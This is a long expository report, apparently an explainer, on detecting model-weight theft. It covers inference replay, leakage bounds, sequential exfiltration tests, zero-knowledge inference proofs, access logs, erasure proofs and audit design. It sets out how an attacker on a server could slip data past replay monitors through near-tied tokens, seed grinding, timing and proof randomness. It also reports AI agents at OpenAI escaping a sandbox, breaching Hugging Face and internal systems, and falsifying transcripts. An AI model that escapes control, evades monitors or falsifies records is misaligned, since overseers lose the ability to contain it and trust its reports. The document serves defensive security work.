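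Even an honest reply rarely matches perfectly, because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a machine rounded to whole numbers, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. AI chips round much more finely, but the order of their additions changes with the number of customers they are serving. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, about 2% of tokens were at points where this could happen.

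The check therefore has to determine whether rounding could explain a mismatch. It uses Token-DiFR, a method that several of the same researchers also describe in a companion paper. Token-DiFR estimates the probability that small numerical errors would have made the server choose the token it sent. Rounding easily explains a difference between totals of 2.3000 and 2.3001, but a difference between 2.3 and 2.5 is much harder to explain.

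The method can also support the inventory of weights. Within 300 tokens of output, it could detect almost perfectly whether a server was running a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight. It would probably soon expose a server that is reported to run a listed model but runs a compressed copy instead.

### How much can still get through

Rinberg and colleagues describe the theft as a game. The attacker on the server receives the seed and a random string of *n* bits, which represents the weights, and writes a reply. A checker sees the seed and the reply and decides whether to raise an alarm. An accomplice outside then tries to reconstruct the string from the reply. The attacker wins if the accomplice gets every bit right and the checker raises no alarm. A checking rule is (*α*, *ε*)-secure if it flags at most a share *α* of honest replies and no attacker's chance of winning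 exceeds that of blind guessing by more than *ε*.

The game leads to a limit that does not depend on guessing the attacker's method. To avoid an alarm, the attacker can send only tokens that the checker accepts. If *A* is the set of acceptable tokens at position *t*, the hidden message can have at most this many bits:

$$\text{leak} \le \sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

A position in a reply can hide no data if only one token is acceptable there, and at most one bit if two are. If a 500-token reply has ten positions with two acceptable tokens and only one acceptable token everywhere else, it can hide at most ten bits, whatever encoding the attacker uses.

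A few misjudged tokens can spoil this result, because a free choice from the model's whole vocabulary carries about 17 bits. With the larger of the two Qwen models, Token-DiFR gave the most suspicious score to about 0.1% of tokens that the server had chosen correctly, so rejecting every token with that score would cause constant false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also consider how highly the model ranked the token. They classify an unlikely token as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top eight candidates, in which case it can carry at most three bits, and as "dangerous" if it ranks lower.

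The tests covered four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights: two Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Each model answered 500 prompts from real conversations, in replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic usable for hidden data, which slows a thief by a factor of at least 200. In the example, stealing 1 TB at 1,000 GB a day takes one day. At 0.5%, only 5 GB of each day's traffic can carry stolen data, so the theft takes 200 days.

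The factor of 200 is relative to a thief who fills every reply with raw data, which even a crude gibberish filter would catch. If the replies have to read normally and each token offers, say, one bit of free choice, 250 billion tokens could hide 31 GB a day, and the theft would take 32 days without replay. Replay would raise that to at least 200 days, roughly a sixfold improvement. The 200-day figure is a worst case for the defender, since it assumes that the thief makes perfect use of every token the checker would accept.

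The number of false alarms is less clear. The paper's summary gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its list of contributions gives 0.01%. At 2 kilobytes a reply, the example developer sends 500 million replies a day. If a thief hid data in 1% of them, replaying one reply in 4,000 would catch about 1,250 of the thief's replies a day and require the replay server to check 62.5 million tokens. If the false-positive rate applies to each token, the security team would receive about 6,000 false alarms a day at 0.01% and more than 600,000 at 1%.

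Developers could reduce the noise itself, which would leave a thief fewer accidental mismatches to hide data in. They can make inference fully repeatable, which slows it somewhat, or use a fixed rule for near-ties, such as always sending the candidate that comes first in the alphabet.

### A test that can run indefinitely

A thief might put a little data into each of many replies, so that no single reply is suspicious enough to trigger an alarm. The checker then has to add up weak evidence across replies. But a checker that tests new data every second, with a small chance of a false alarm each time, will eventually raise a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem. Warr works for Anthropic and also contributed to the earlier paper.

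Their test works as follows:

1. The trusted server replays a reply and notes every mismatch. It also notes the margin at that position, meaning the gap between the two leading totals.
2. It asks seven yes-or-no questions about the whole reply. The easiest to satisfy is whether the reply contains any mismatch at all. The others ask whether it contains a mismatch at a position where the margin was larger than a certain value, with a higher value for each question.
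3. Before monitoring starts, the developer measures how often honest replies produce a "yes" to each question, and sets a cautious upper limit on that rate.
4. Each question starts with a score of 1. After every reply, the test multiplies the score by a number above 1 for a "yes" and by a number of at most 1 for a "no".
5. The test raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200.

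The factor for each reply is:

$$E = 1 + \lambda (A - q)$$

Here *A* is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no", and *q* is the upper limit on the honest rate. The test sets *λ*, which is like the size of a bet, from earlier replies only. *λ* is zero unless those replies suggest that "yes" has become more common than *q*.

Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. A "yes" then multiplies the score by 5.5, and a "no" halves it. If honest replies produce a "yes" 10% of the time, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. But three suspicious replies in a row would raise it from 1 to about 166.

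Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, implies that a score of this kind has at most a one in 200 chance, or 0.5%, of ever reaching 200 in honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues add another 0.5% for the possibility that the measured honest rates were wrong. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long the test runs. If the example developer ran a separate test for each of its 1,000 servers, it should expect at most ten false alarms in total.

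This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software remain similar to those used to measure the honest rates. A developer that updates its software every week would have to remeasure the rates weekly. Customers' questions also change, and an attacker's accomplice can send prompts chosen to produce many near-ties.

The results depend heavily on whether the attacker knows the random offsets. A "seed-blind" attacker sees the model's scores but not the offsets, so it cannot tell which token the server should send. The test caught this attacker in all 1,000 simulated streams of replies for each of four models. The median number of replies before the alarm ranged from 6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 14 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and no honest stream caused an alarm.

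If the example developer replayed one reply in 4,000, it would check 125 replies a day from server 417. It would check fourteen in less than three hours. In that time, an attacker on that server who didn't know the seed could send only about 0.4 MB of the model at the rate tested.

By contrast, the earlier method missed every seed-blind stream and falsely flagged every honest one when Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set it to raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left open how to combine results over time.

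A "seed-aware" attacker can calculate which token the server should send and how close the runner-up came. The attacker hides data only where the two tokens are nearly tied and sends the correct token everywhere else. The table shows the fastest seed-aware attack tested on each model and how long that attack would take with the example's traffic.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams caught within 250 replies | Time to send 1 TB |
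| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% | About 900 days |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% | About 690 days |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0474 | 100% | About 680 days |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% | About 1,050 days |

In the last row, 250 billion tokens a day at 0.0304 bits each carry 7.6 billion bits, or 0.95 GB. Sending 1,000 GB at that rate takes about 1,050 days. The attack on OLMoE is more worrying because it is 50% faster and the test almost never caught it.

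The test failed on two models, both of them mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. A tiny rounding difference may send a token through different parts and change the scores much more than it would in other models. On these two models, 1.6% to 1.8% of honest tokens failed to match, compared with about 0.5% on the other two, so an attacker has more honest errors to imitate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested only four models, so they treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

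The streams covered only 250 replies. The example fleet sends that many in less than a twentieth of a second, so a real monitor could collect far more evidence. Whether that would help depends on the honest rates, which the test measured from only 125 replies. Even if none of those replies produced a "yes" to a question, the upper limit on the rate would be 5.6%, and an attacker who stayed below it could continue forever without being detected. With a million honest replies and still no "yes", the limit would fall below one in 100,000. More calibration would probably catch some of the attacks that the test missed, though not an attacker who imitates the honest errors exactly.

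A developer should probably assume that the attacker is seed-aware. The server needs the offsets to choose its tokens, so an intruder who has taken it over can normally read them. To keep an attacker seed-blind, the developer would have to let another machine make the random choice. In the strictest design by Rinberg and colleagues, the server receives the randomness for the next token only after it has committed to the current one. The two machines must therefore communicate constantly, which could slow the service.

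None of these rates is low enough to protect small secrets. At 0.0304 bits per token, a 32-byte decryption key needs about 8,400 tokens, or 17 replies of 500 tokens. An attacker on server 417 could therefore send out the key within seconds and use it to decrypt a copy of the weights stolen elsewhere. This is another reason to encrypt backups with a different key from the one running servers receive.

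### Compression shortens every estimate

A thief could take a compressed copy of a model's weights instead of the original file. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, which take up 800 GB at 16 bits each. A third party has published a version with four bits per weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That version takes up about 200 GB.

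A thief can probably accept stronger compression than a company that serves customers can. The company wants a compressed model to run fast and answer almost as well as the original. The thief can spend days unpacking the file and then train the damaged model further to recover some of its abilities. The table therefore includes a hypothetical version with two bits per weight.

| Data leaving per day | 1 TB (16 bits) | 250 GB (4 bits) | 125 GB (2 bits) |
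| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 GB, with no check on the replies | 1 day | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 5 GB, the replay bound | 200 days | 50 days | 25 days |
| 0.95 GB, the undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,050 days | 260 days | 130 days |

The defender's best argument is that a model loses value as newer ones appear. Rinberg and colleagues note that a leak lasting months or years may finish only when the stolen model is no longer worth having. That argument is fairly strong if the leak takes 1,050 days and weak if it takes 130. Traffic matters just as much, because doubling a service's output halves every leakage time in the table. A developer that quotes a leakage time to a regulator should therefore state the compression and daily traffic it assumed, and recalculate the time when either changes.

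### FlashProve and the random choice of tokens

Replay requires a second machine with the weights, and outsiders have to trust that machine's results. FlashProve, a prototype Anthropic published on 2 November 2026, replaces the second machine with a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model computed a particular reply. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, and anyone who has the commitment, the prompt and the reply can then check the proof.

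Anthropic tested FlashProve on the four-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one Nvidia H100 processes about 110 tokens per second, and that a proof for a 1,024-token request takes up about 19 MB, which an ordinary processor checks in 17 to 21 seconds. It also reports that the commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests, which the example service would use up in 46 minutes.

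Producing the proofs takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with ordinary software, but FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae reports that, by Anthropic's account, VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the same task.

If each of the example's 500 million daily exchanges filled 1,024 tokens, the developer would need about 54,000 H100s to prove them all, while the service itself runs on 8,000 accelerators. Proving one exchange in 4,000 would take about 14 H100s, which is an acceptable number.

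The bigger limitation for detecting theft is that the proof does not cover the random choice of tokens. It applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. According to Infobae, a reply produced with ordinary arithmetic or random sampling may differ from what the proof covers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number version at every position.

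FlashProve also has a looser rule that accepts tokens with somewhat lower scores. According to Ticong, passing this rule does not establish how the text was generated, so a thief could pass while choosing between two good candidate tokens to encode a bit. The strict rule would prevent this because the prompt alone would determine every word of the reply. For this protection, a developer would have to run its service on the whole-number version and give up random variation, so customers who repeated a question would always get the same answer.

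The proof covers only the token positions selected for checking. Anthropic's main benchmark checked one generated token per request, but checking every token in the reply did not measurably change the speed. An auditor would have to require checks on every token, since a thief could use any unchecked position. The prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only with mixture-of-experts models. Anthropic also warns that the time taken to produce a proof could reveal something about the weights.

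The proofs could also carry the weights out. At 19 MB each, the proofs for one exchange in 4,000 would total 2.4 TB a day, more than twice as much data as all the replies. Zero-knowledge proofs contain random numbers that hide the secret data, and a compromised prover might choose those numbers to encode pieces of the model. The developer should therefore have the proofs checked inside the perimeter and let only the results of the checks leave.

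FlashProve seems more useful for the related question of whether customers receive the model that an outside evaluator tested. Here too, the evaluator has to get the commitment from someone other than the company under examination. Anthropic has formally proved some of the protocol's security properties, but the proofs do not cover the fast checking program. Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has not announced any plan to use it for Claude.

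### What the outsider has to trust

An outsider who relies on replay must first trust the replay server. The server could run auditor-approved software in a TEE and record its results in the witnessed log, so that the outsider need not take the developer's word for them. The server also needs the weights, so it should be listed in the inventory and kept inside the perimeter. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it almost completely from other networks, which is possible because it does not have to process requests as fast as customers send them.

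The replay server must have the correct copy of the model. If an attacker changed the approved model to reveal its weights in response to a certain prompt, the replay would produce the same reply and find no mismatch.

Nobody should be able to predict which replies the server will check. The gateway could log a hash of the day's replies. After the witnesses have signed the log, an auditor could supply a random number that determines the sample. By then, an attacker can no longer change the replies or avoid the sampled ones.

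The gateway or the customer also has to choose each seed before the server starts to write. If a compromised server could choose its own seeds, it could try a thousand of them and keep the one that produced the opening words it wanted. The replay would still match, but each reply would carry about ten hidden bits. At 500 million replies a day, the server could leak 0.6 GB a day.

The calculations assume that data leaves only through the recorded text. A server that sends its reply word by word could also encode data in the length of the pauses. Replaying the text or counting the bytes would not reveal this, but the gateway can prevent it by collecting the words and sending them at fixed intervals. Error messages, monitoring data and software updates need their own limits, and an inspector has to confirm that no other cable leaves the building.

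The developer has its own reasons to accept these checks. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that verifying inference protects developers against insiders who tamper with a model. Replay also finds ordinary software faults, so a developer might install it for reliability and give an auditor access to the results later.

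## What a clean record shows about theft

Copying model weights leaves the original files in place, so an inspector cannot detect copies elsewhere by counting the developer's files. An access log entry can prove that the broker released the key to server 417 on a certain morning, but a log without suspicious entries shows only that nobody stole the weights in a way that the log would have recorded.

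How much a clean record shows therefore depends on which thefts would have left a trace in it. The table assumes that the example developer uses all the measures described so far, including accountable decryption, and each works as designed. "Prevented" means that the measure stops the theft, "detectable" means that the theft leaves a trace someone could find, and "invisible" means that the evidence looks the same as in a year without theft.

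| Route | Attestation | Key-release log | Checks on outgoing data | Search of storage | Seals and inspections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key request from an unapproved machine | Prevented | Detectable | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Key request that bypasses the log | Invisible | Prevented | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Unlisted, readable copy | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Detectable | Invisible |
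| Copy made before logging began | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |
| Authorized person misusing access | Invisible | Detectable | Detectable | Invisible | Invisible |
| Flaw in approved software | Invisible | Invisible | Detectable | Invisible | Invisible |
| Physical extraction from a running server | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Detectable |
| Imitation of the model from its replies | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible | Invisible |

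A log can record a theft without anyone recognising it as one. An engineer who decrypts a backup to sell it produces the same log entry, with the same approvals and a plausible purpose, as one who decrypts it for testing. The auditor can tell them apart only by finding out what happened to the files afterwards.

No later measure can reveal a copy that somebody took before the records began. If the developer finished training in March and started its log in June, the log provides no information about the three months in between. A record can cover a model's whole history only if these measures were in place from the first day of training.

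Remote attestation and access logs cannot reveal imitation, which RAND counts among the risks to a model's weights. To detect imitation, the developer would have to look in its customer records.

A clean record also has to identify the model it covers. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a security claim is of little use if later readers cannot determine which system it was about. They collected 69,600 observations of an identifier that OpenAI returns with its models' replies, covering six model names over two months. None of the six names referred to the same configuration throughout. The changes could have been in the serving software rather than the weights, but an outsider could not tell. A developer should therefore state which weights, identified by hash, and which dates its record covers. A clean record for May's version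 does not cover a version that the developer fine-tuned in June.

### What a clean year is worth

A relying party can estimate how much a clean year should reassure it. The inputs below are purely illustrative:

- There is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights within a year.
- 60% of thefts use routes inside the attested perimeter.
- The evidence reveals 90% of the thefts inside the perimeter and none of the others.
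- In 5% of years without a theft, there is a false alarm.

Applied to 10,000 developers over one year, these inputs give the following numbers.

| | Developers | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft inside the perimeter | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Theft outside the perimeter | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| No theft | 9,500 | 475 | 9,025 |

Of the 9,255 developers with a clean year, 230 have lost their weights without knowing it, which is about 2.5%. In general, if *p* is the chance of theft, *c* the share of thefts inside the perimeter, *d* the detection rate there and *f* the false-alarm rate:

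$$P(\text{theft} \mid \text{clean year}) = \frac{p(1-cd)}{p(1-cd) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

(The formula leaves out false alarms at developers with an undetected theft. Including them would lower the result to 2.4%.)

A clean year thus halves the estimated chance of theft, from 5% to 2.5%. An alarm changes the estimate much more, raising it from 5% to 36%, because 270 of the 745 alarms are genuine.

If the developer improves its tests until they catch every theft inside the perimeter, that removes only the 30 missed thefts in the first row, and the chance of theft after a clean year falls to about 2.2%. If the developer instead leaves detection at 90% and extends the perimeter and its checks to cover 95% of thefts, the chance falls to about 0.8%.

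Coverage matters more here because most of the undetected thefts happen where nobody is looking. Each additional percentage point of coverage reveals 4.5 more thefts among the 10,000 developers, compared with three for each point of detection. Coverage also has more room to improve, with 40 points left to gain compared with ten for detection. With these numbers, searching for forgotten disks is probably a better use of money than refining the replay of replies. A developer with 95% coverage and 50% detection should instead improve its tests first.

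All these inputs are hard to estimate, including the chance of theft. The leaks of leading models that RAND counted became public, but a theft that stayed secret would not appear in any statistics. People who disagree about the chance of theft can still agree on how strong the evidence is. A clean year should roughly halve their estimates, from 1% to about 0.5% for one person, or from 20% to about 11% for another.

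The 60% is a share of thefts, not of machines or possible routes, so it depends on which routes thieves choose. If half of those who would have attacked inside the perimeter learn about the monitoring and use a route outside it, coverage falls to 30% and the chance of theft after a clean year rises to 3.9%. Better monitoring can therefore make a clean record less informative, although it may also persuade some thieves to give up.

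The detection rate depends on who the thief is. A developer can measure it by staging thefts of decoy models, but its testers may not think of the methods that a state would use. If the suspect is the developer itself, forged attestation reports could bring the rate close to zero. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Commercial providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them, but Ansari considers none adequate against a highly capable, state-level operator of the model. These ratings are one expert's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five the same readiness score.

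Several clean years also leave room for an undetected theft. If each year is independent and leaves a 2.5% chance of one, the chance of at least one theft in five clean years is about 12%. Without any evidence, it would be 23%.

### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

The theft of a Microsoft key, which hackers used in 2023 to read the email of senior American officials, shows how much can depend on old records. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of American officials and outside security experts.

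Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. A token is a digital pass that a mail server accepts as proof that the user has logged in. Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. Its staff replaced such keys by hand, and stopped altogether that year after a major outage linked to the process. No system warned them that an old key was still valid. Because of a separate error, Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for businesses, also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key, so whoever had the key could open practically any mailbox there.

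A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, was doing this by 15 May 2023. It may have started earlier, because Microsoft based that date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

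The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. In mid-June, the team received an alert from a rule it had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule flagged unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over users' devices. Ten days after the State Department's report, it discovered that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key.

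Investigators could then reconstruct much of what the hackers had done with the key. After Microsoft withdrew it, none of the company's own systems used it, so every new signature had to come from the hackers. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, simulated the email theft with its own tokens and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating entries in the premium log. AI developers could run the same kind of test by repeating an attack on a decoy to see whether the log records it, which they can't learn from a clean log alone.

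Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including an insider who took it when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months later, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

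Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the key's theft to April 2021, when a signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory. According to this account, staff moved the snapshot, which contained the key, to a less protected network, where the hackers later took over an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that "due to log retention policies" it had no logs of the theft, but it called this the most probable explanation.

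Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never found a snapshot with the key in it. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public account until March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not judge their own risk. It is also unresolved whether the hackers took other keys.

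The British victims did not have the premium log, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had difficulty verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity. Microsoft first gave the Commerce Department 21 June as the date the hackers accessed its data, but logs later showed access on 6 June. Microsoft could turn on detailed logging for a victim, but it could not recover earlier activity that had not been logged.

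This theft was still easier to detect than a theft of weights would be. Storm-0558 had to return to Microsoft's servers every time it used the key, and a customer noticed the activity in its own logs. If the group had stolen the key and never used it, Microsoft would probably still believe the key was safe. Someone who steals a model can run it on other computers without ever contacting the developer's servers again.

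The Board recommends that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as the key is in use, plus at least two years. For the most valuable types of log, it suggests ten years or more. Weights have no expiry date, so a developer should start the retention period when the model is no longer worth stealing, which may be long after customers stop using it. Ten years of the example developer's key-release log would take up about 5.5 GB, so storage cost is no reason to delete it.

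### Outside investigators at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident, and the outsiders relied on OpenAI's records.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the arrangement. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a more complete set. A small part of the activity was still missing, and the agents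 had falsified small parts of some transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

The investigators learned far more than a press statement would have told them, but the events most relevant to the security of weights were outside the agreed scope. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and obtained credentials for several internal systems. METR did not investigate this attack, so its report provides no independent evidence about whether the agents could have reached any weights. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to check its understanding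 of what the agents did inside its network. OpenAI has since announced further controls on access to model weights.

The incident also shows why a detection rate has to account for how people respond to alerts. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents scanning the research network. The staff on duty traced the scanning to a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software packages, and they took the server offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face's systems followed between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. As with Microsoft, an outside victim noticed first, but a theft of weights may have no outside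 victim to raise the alarm.

The same report says that OpenAI has "no evidence" linking some of its agents' activity in May to the later attack, and that this activity belonged to an unrelated research task, which is some reason to accept the conclusion. On its own, "no evidence" could mean that complete records ruled out a connection or that the relevant records did not exist. A developer that reports no evidence of theft should say which records it searched, which dates they covered, and whether the suspected kind of theft would have appeared in them.

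According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to trace the causes of such behaviour, work that could take weeks or months. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party with editorial independence and the same kind of access as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

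Better access would help, and so would records that outsiders can authenticate. If independent witnesses had countersigned OpenAI's logs each day in July, METR could have checked that nobody had changed or removed entries since. The countersignatures would not have exposed the passages that agents falsified before the transcripts entered the log. The Cyber Safety Review Board was in a stronger position because it interviewed 20 organisations, and at least one of them, the State Department, had its own detailed logs.

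### Proofs of erasure

Sometimes a developer wants to show that a particular machine no longer contains the weights, for example when it sells old servers or ends a contract with a partner cloud. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, names retired devices and changes of ownership as the occasions on which erasure is useful. A proof of secure erasure offers evidence by filling the whole memory with something else. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

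1. The verifier sends the device as much random data as the device can store.
2. The device writes the data over everything in its memory.
3. The verifier sends a challenge that the device could not have predicted.
4. The device returns a hash of the challenge and all the stored data, and the verifier compares it with its own calculation.

The verifier's data must be random because random data cannot be compressed. If someone secretly keeps the 250 GB version of the example model on a 10 TB disk, the disk has room for only 9.75 TB of that data, and the device cannot calculate the right hash. *Remote Attestation* describes erasure as a software update in which the verifier sends only zeros, but a device could store "all zeros" in a few bytes and keep the weights.

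This simple method does not rely on a manufacturer's signing key, so a thief gains nothing by extracting one. But at 250 MB per second, filling a 10 TB disk takes 11 hours, and reading the data back takes another 11.

The proof fails if the device can get outside help. A server with a hidden network connection could keep the weights, store some of the random data on another computer, and fetch that data when the challenge arrives. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that the literature commonly assumes the device receives no such help. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) found no earlier software-only method that had a formal security proof without this assumption. An inspector could instead measure how quickly the device replies, since contacting a distant computer would cause a delay. The inspector of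 a physical server could also unplug every network cable and shield the machine, but a developer renting a virtual machine can do neither.

Solid-state disks also contain spare capacity that the computer cannot normally address, often around 7%. On a 10 TB disk that is 700 GB, more than enough to hide the compressed model, so the inspector needs to know the disk's true capacity and have a way to overwrite all of it. Much of the research cited in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) concerns sensors and other small devices, and applying it to AI servers would take further work. For discarded disks, physical destruction in front of a witness is probably easier.

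Even a perfect proof covers only one device at one moment. The owner could have copied the weights to another disk the day before, or could restore them from a backup an hour later. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) points out that a one-time proof is also not enough when personal data is deleted from a trained model, because the user needs to know that nobody put the data back. A developer can reduce this risk by erasing a whole cluster at once and keeping it disconnected until it leaves the building, but copies elsewhere would remain.

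Erasure proofs are even less useful for decryption keys. A 32-byte key fits on a scrap of paper.

### Questions that records can answer

Access records are more useful when investigators have a specific event to explain. Suppose a compressed copy of one of the example developer's models appears on a public forum on 2 June. Its hash matches nothing in the inventory, but investigators compare its weights with those of each listed version and find that it came from a fine-tuned version created on 3 March.

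The log shows that the broker released the key for this version to 40 of the 1,000 servers, and that all 40 had stopped using it by 24 March. It shows no release of the separate backup key. If the accountable-decryption device held the only copy of that key, the thief cannot have decrypted a backup. The investigators can start with 40 servers and 2,520 key releases, rather than the more than 270,000 releases to the whole fleet between March and June.

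The same records help to date the theft. Nobody can have stolen the version before 3 March or taken it from a server's memory after 24 March. If the meters on the outgoing links show that 250 GB more left between 11 and 13 March than customers paid for, the investigators have a likely date. They can then look for other losses from the same days, and the developer can tell customers and regulators which later models are less likely to have been affected.

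A witnessed log can also expose a false statement. If the developer told a regulator in April that only listed machines had ever received a key, one entry for an unlisted machine would disprove it, and the developer could not delete that entry unnoticed. Microsoft's mistaken explanation stood for six months partly because there were no records from 2021 of access to the key to check it against.

Honest developers also benefit. A former employee might allege that managers secretly decrypted a backup on the night of 14 May. Although the developer cannot prove that nobody has ever stolen its weights, it can prove that the device did not decrypt that backup that night.

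## Using the evidence in audits, regulation and agreements between states

Attestation reports and access logs are of little use to a regulator unless somebody outside the company checks them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American systems for enforcing security rules, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. In two of them, the government at first let organisations vouch for themselves. The health department relied mainly on self-assessments to enforce HIPAA, the medical privacy law, and found widespread violations once it began auditing a sample. The Defense Department accepted contractors' signed statements about their cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found basic gaps such as missing multifactor authentication.

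A relying party therefore has to decide in advance who checks the machine evidence, when the evidence arrives, and what happens if a check fails. The following procedure would suit the example developer, which has 1,000 servers and 3,000 key releases a day.

### Who runs the verifier

The developer's key broker contains a verifier that checks within seconds whether server 417 may receive the key. The relying party needs a second verifier that repeats the checks afterwards, using software and staff that the developer does not control.

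A regulator could have an auditing firm check the evidence. The firm would work on the developer's premises or use an auditable enclave, so that chip identifiers and approvers' names stay on site. The developer can pay the fee, but the regulator should choose the firm and write its instructions, because an auditor that the developer can dismiss has a reason to accept weak explanations.

A regulator with enough engineers could run the verifier itself. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates the staffing of the AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models in the EU. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. In their statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also assume that the chapter will apply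 to only about 5 to 15 companies. A regulator could visit all of them, whereas the US health department can audit only a few of the more than one million organisations covered by HIPAA.

### A schedule and a list of failures

| Evidence | How often it arrives | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed root of the access log | Every ten minutes | The witnesses |
| Attestation reports | At each start | The key broker at once, the outside verifier overnight |
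| Restart records and meter readings | Daily | The outside verifier |
| New exceptions and reference values | Within an hour of approval | The outside verifier |
| Seals on 50 randomly chosen servers | Monthly | Inspectors |
| Search of storage for unlisted copies | Every three months | The auditor's staff |

This schedule would rarely interrupt a theft, since server 417 could send out the whole model in 80 seconds. Frequent checks are still useful because other evidence is lost over time. If the data centre keeps camera recordings for 30 days, an auditor who notices a suspicious key release after six weeks can no longer see who stood beside the server.

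The parties should also agree on what counts as a failure and how serious it is.

| Failure | Who hears of it, and when | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A server fails attestation and the broker withholds the key | The developer's security team, at once | Repair, with a note in the monthly report |
| Key releases and restarts do not match | The developer and the auditor, the next morning | An explanation within 24 hours, otherwise an inspection |
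| No new signed root appears for a day | The auditor and the regulator, the same day | The day counts as one without evidence; a second such day triggers an inspection |
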